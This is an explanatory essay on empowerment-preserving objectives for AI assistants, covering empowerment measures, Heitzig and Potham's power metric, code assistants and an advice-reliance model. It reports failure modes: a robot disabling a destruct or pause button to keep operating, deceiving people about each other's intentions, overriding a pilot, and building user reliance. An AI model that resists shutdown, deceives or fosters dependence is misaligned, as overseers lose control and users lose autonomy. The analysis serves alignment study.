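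These experiments measured the models' choices, which users may not follow. A bold investor can ignore a chatbot's cautious advice, but may not notice that an agent controlling their account has been turning down risks they would have taken.

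## Objectives that protect what people are able to do

An agent that turns down risks on its user's behalf narrows what can happen to that user. Some researchers have instead designed objectives that increase when people can bring about more of the things they might want. A variance penalty can reward an agent for constraining someone, but doing so would usually lower the agent's score under these objectives.

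### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. It is the most information that a person's actions can carry about what happens next. If A is the person's action and S the state that follows, empowerment is

max over p(A) of { entropy(S) − entropy(S|A) },

where p(A) is how often the person takes each action. Someone who can open either of two doors has 1 bit of empowerment. If the doors open at random whatever the person does, both entropies are 1 bit and the person has no empowerment.

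The subtraction leaves only the variation in outcomes that the person's actions determine. This variation resembles the human term in the variance of returns, except that it is measured in bits and over states. An empowerment objective therefore rewards something close to what a mean-variance objective penalizes.

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment. In one simulation, four heavy blocks surrounded a person who wanted to reach a square on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but didn't know which square was the goal. With the empowerment objective, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that tried to infer the goal from a list of candidates did equally well, and faster, when the list had only two squares and one was right. When the true goal wasn't on the list, success fell to 55%. That assistant sometimes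 pushed a block onto the goal, and the person then stood beside the block and gave the assistant no further clues.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people try to land a simulated spacecraft with a copilot that could override them. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for this task, so the copilot's bonus was the variance of the craft's final positions over ten random continuations. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one that had no bonus. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, probably because landing ends the game and so removes all other options.

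In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) replaced the maximum in the formula with the person's actual behaviour, which they call effective empowerment. This version is easier to estimate, and they proved that it gives a lower limit on the average reward people earn if the assistant looks far enough ahead and people's wishes are spread evenly over all possible states. With a simulated cook in three Overcooked kitchens, teams with their assistant scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3, compared with 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 for teams with an assistant that moved at random. Du and colleagues' method did worse than the random assistant in all three kitchens.

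Like the hovering copilot, such an assistant may object to choices that reduce people's options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximized the family's options might discourage them from having the child.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham's 2025 proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, counts goals instead of measuring information. The robot's calculation goes roughly as follows:

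1. It lists goals the person might have. Each goal is an event, such as being home by seven. The robot doesn't guess which goal the person actually has.
2. For each goal, it predicts what the person would do to reach it. The prediction mixes habit with deliberate choice, which is usually right but sometimes mistaken. It also includes what the person expects of others, which may come from social norms.
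3. It works out V(g), the probability that goal g comes about, given what the robot and other people would really do.
4. It combines these probabilities into the person's power, W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, with ζ = 2.
5. It combines everyone's power into a reward for that moment, −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η, with ξ = 1 and η = 1.1, and plans for a high total over time.

Someone who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. The exponent ζ makes the measure risk-averse. With ζ = 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

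The last step adds aversion to both inequality and risk, because losing one bit of power lowers the reward by more than gaining one raises it. The robot would rather leave someone with 2 bits for certain than with an even chance of 1 or 3. It would also never take away a person's last choice between two certain outcomes to benefit someone who already has at least that much power, however large the benefit.

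A person's goals can change from day to day without lowering W, because the robot counts the goals they could reach, regardless of which one they pick. It therefore gains nothing by making their wishes steadier. People's mistakes do lower W, and so does any uncertainty about what the robot will do. In the model, people expect the worst of anything the robot hasn't ruled out, so the robot gains by making itself predictable through commitments, such as labelling its buttons and following the labels.

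A robot whose objective is to protect what people are able to do also follows social norms without a separate rule. If people expect one another to drive on the right, a robot that drives on the left will cause collisions, which reduce what people are able to do.

Heitzig and Potham tested the method in one small simulated grid, where a locked door separated a person from most of the squares they might want to reach. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Their other results come from calculations about simplified situations.

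### When caution about people's options restricts them

In one of these situations, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time. The robot does best by asking them to confirm it twice. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, this raises the chance of getting what they want from 90% to about 99%, after a small deduction for the delay. If people get confused by long menus, the robot offers

(e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

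options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. At β = 2 this is about six. The person would then pick correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 88% from a menu of two, but the wider choice makes up for the errors.

If people make too many errors, the robot may take the choice away. Suppose it can do task A or task B, and the person presses the right button with probability p. Having two buttons gives the person log₂(2p²) bits of power. If the robot does task A without waiting, they have 0 bits, because one outcome is certain. The buttons therefore give them more power only if p is above about 0.71. With ζ = 1, the buttons would give them more power whenever they did better than chance, so when p is between 0.5 and 0.71, the person loses the choice because of the preference for reliability.

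*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) adopts the axiom that shifting a person's capability from a harder goal to an easier one must increase their power. For example, if someone's probabilities of reaching two goals change from 45% and 55% to 40% and 60%, the sum of their squares rises from 0.505 to 0.52. A robot could therefore gain by making common choices easier at the expense of unusual ones, even though it never penalizes anyone for making an unusual choice.

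The aggregate's risk aversion can also restrict people. In another example from the 2025 paper, the robot can give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. Having the pill adds an option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If the person can otherwise reach 100 goals and the robot plans far ahead, it provides the pill only if the chance of their taking it at each step is below about one in a million. A robot that added up the V(g)^ζ values, with no further aversion to risk or inequality, would accept a chance of about one in ten thousand. Few people would mind the stricter limit for this pill, but the same reasoning applies to any choice that permanently rules out others, including having a child.

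A robot that calculates that people can do more with its help also has a reason to stay in operation. Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, and 1% of the time would press a button that destroys it. The robot never enables that button. If they would press it 0.1% of the time, the robot enables it only if they could still reach about 92 goals alone. The robot usually leaves a pause button working, but may disable that too if the person could do very little without the robot.

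The robot may even deceive people. In one game, two people each succeed 75% of the time if both cooperate, but each prefers to defect if the other cooperates. Left to themselves, they may settle on an outcome where one always succeeds and the other succeeds a third of the time. The robot gets a higher score by convincing each person that the other will defect, because both then cooperate. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper suggests penalizing the gap between what people believe about one another and what they will do.

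### Assistants built on language models

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code. A person who types something predictable conveys little information, so their effective empowerment at that point is low. The assistant should write that part and leave the real decisions to the person. To train it, the researchers cut off existing programs at random points and picked the longest continuation to which a language model assigned a high enough probability. The assistant learned to write that much and then stop.

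In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained model whose suggestions had a length limit. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But the trained assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person instead of 333), and these were about half as long. People may have preferred it because it interrupted them less, whether or not its suggestions ended in the right places.

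This assistant leaves a decision to the person when their choice is hard to predict. It may still make people's work more alike, because it fills in whatever a model can easily predict. For example, it would probably still suggest 42 as the random seed. Predictable choices can also matter a great deal. Someone who nearly always signs a contract may still want to decide about the next one.

Even an assistant that only gives advice can reduce a person's power over time. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with ε, the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each message, the new value is

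(1 − d)·ε + c·(1 − ε),

where c is how strongly the message builds reliance and d is how quickly reliance fades. With c = 0.2 and d = 0.1, ε settles at two thirds. Oberman defines a person's power as what they can guarantee themselves whatever the adviser says, which is a stricter kind of caution than Heitzig and Potham's. If the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, a higher ε never increases this guarantee and may reduce it.

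An adviser that earns reward for approval in each round gains by building reliance if it looks far enough ahead. In Oberman's worked example, the optimal adviser never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, and a fixed cap on ε limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose. The model leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, and no one has yet compared it with real conversations. To reduce dependence, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose making the system plan as though it might start acting at random at any moment, which would give it an incentive to keep people capable of managing without it.

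### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that increases its user's power can reduce someone else's. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so other teams can't plan their work. In their grids, an assistant that maximized the user's effective empowerment reduced a bystander's influence in 43% of layouts when it could only push boxes and in 56% when it could also pull them. In one layout, it occupied the square the bystander was trying to reach.

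Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new objective increased it in 52% and made no clear difference in the rest. But the user earned less reward, and the researchers had no principled way to decide how much weight to give each person.

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives more weight to people with less power. This would protect a bystander who was about to lose their last choice, but it doesn't determine whose claim is better. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes a conflict between claims over the right to be forgotten. A person who gets a record erased gains control over their past, but others lose the ability to publish or find it. The formula would decide by how many options each side has left, so it could give the wrong answer both to a rich man hiding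 a fraud and to a poor man hiding an old illness.

### Penalizing only the variation that remains

All these objectives need a model of what people can do. A simpler repair is the variance penalty without the human term:

E[G] − λ·E[Var(G|H)].

The following derivation is original, and its numbers are invented. In the car example, Var(G|H) is zero for every action, so each action's score is its average. Leaving the person alone has the highest score, 8, so the assistant does that at every λ.

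But when traffic is calmer at five than at six, the assistant can still gain by pressing the person to leave at five. Suppose the return has a variance of 1 for departures at five and 9 for departures at six. Leaving the person alone scores 8 − 5λ. If the assistant presses them always to leave at five, the average return is 10 minus 2.5 for lost goodwill, so the score is 7.5 − λ. The assistant presses when λ is above 0.125. If pressing reduced goodwill by only 1.5, the average return would be 8.5, and the assistant would press even at λ = 0.

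A designer could remove both incentives by scoring the assistant as if the person still chose each hour as often as they would if left alone. Pressing would then return 7.5 at five and 3.5 at six, for a score of 5.5 − 5λ, which is always worse than leaving the person alone. The designer would have to estimate what the person would have done, so this approach has the same baseline problems as side-effect penalties and penalties on preference shift.

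The restricted penalty also leaves out real dangers that depend on what people do. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a pedestrian who steps into the road 1% of the time. If the car keeps its speed, the return is 10 when the pedestrian waits and −500 when they step out. If it slows down, the return is 4 either way.

| What the car does | Average return | Human term | Variance once the pedestrian's action is known |
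|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 4.9 | about 2,575 | 0 |
| Slows down | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With the full variance penalty, the car slows down at any λ above about 0.00035. With the restricted penalty, it keeps its speed at every λ, because all the variance comes from the pedestrian's choice, which that penalty leaves out. People would want the car to hedge here by slowing down, and it does so only when the penalty includes the human term.

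The human term therefore covers both an office worker's freedom to leave late and the risk of running someone over. A designer could drop the term for departure times and keep it for people stepping into the road, but would have to decide in advance which kinds of behaviour to protect and which to treat as hazards. A larger penalty for collisions would also make the car slow down, if the designer had anticipated them.

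### Rewarding variety itself

If penalizing human variation leads agents to suppress it, a designer might reward it instead, but an agent could then raise its score by disrupting people's plans. The table compares four situations in which a person leaves work when their car arrives, at either five or six. All figures are in bits.

| Situation | Variety of departure times | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Human power (ζ = 2) |
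|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person picks an hour on a whim and the car comes then | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The person could pick either hour but always picks five | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The assistant has fixed the hour at five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The car comes at five or six at random, whatever the person asks | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

An agent rewarded for variety gets the same reward whether a person's departure times vary by choice or because their car is unreliable. The same is true whether someone always leaves at five by preference or because they have no choice. Suppose a father always leaves at five to collect his daughter from school. The agent would gain a full bit by making his car unreliable, and about as much by moving his meetings around.

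Two of the practical measures of empowerment have related weaknesses. Effective empowerment is zero for the father, so an assistant could increase it by making him less sure when to leave. The variance measure that Du and colleagues used with the spacecraft treats random outcomes as if the person had controlled them, so the unreliable car would score as high as the reliable one. They note that the measure relies on the noise being the same in every state.

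Varied behavior is evidence of freedom only when people's own choices produce it, and a person with steady habits may be just as free. Empowerment in its original form and Heitzig and Potham's measure both fully count the six o'clock car as an option for the father, even though he never orders it. But the last two rows differ under Heitzig and Potham's measure, which rates a fixed hour above a random one. An assistant that couldn't make the car reliable would therefore score higher on that measure by fixing the hour.
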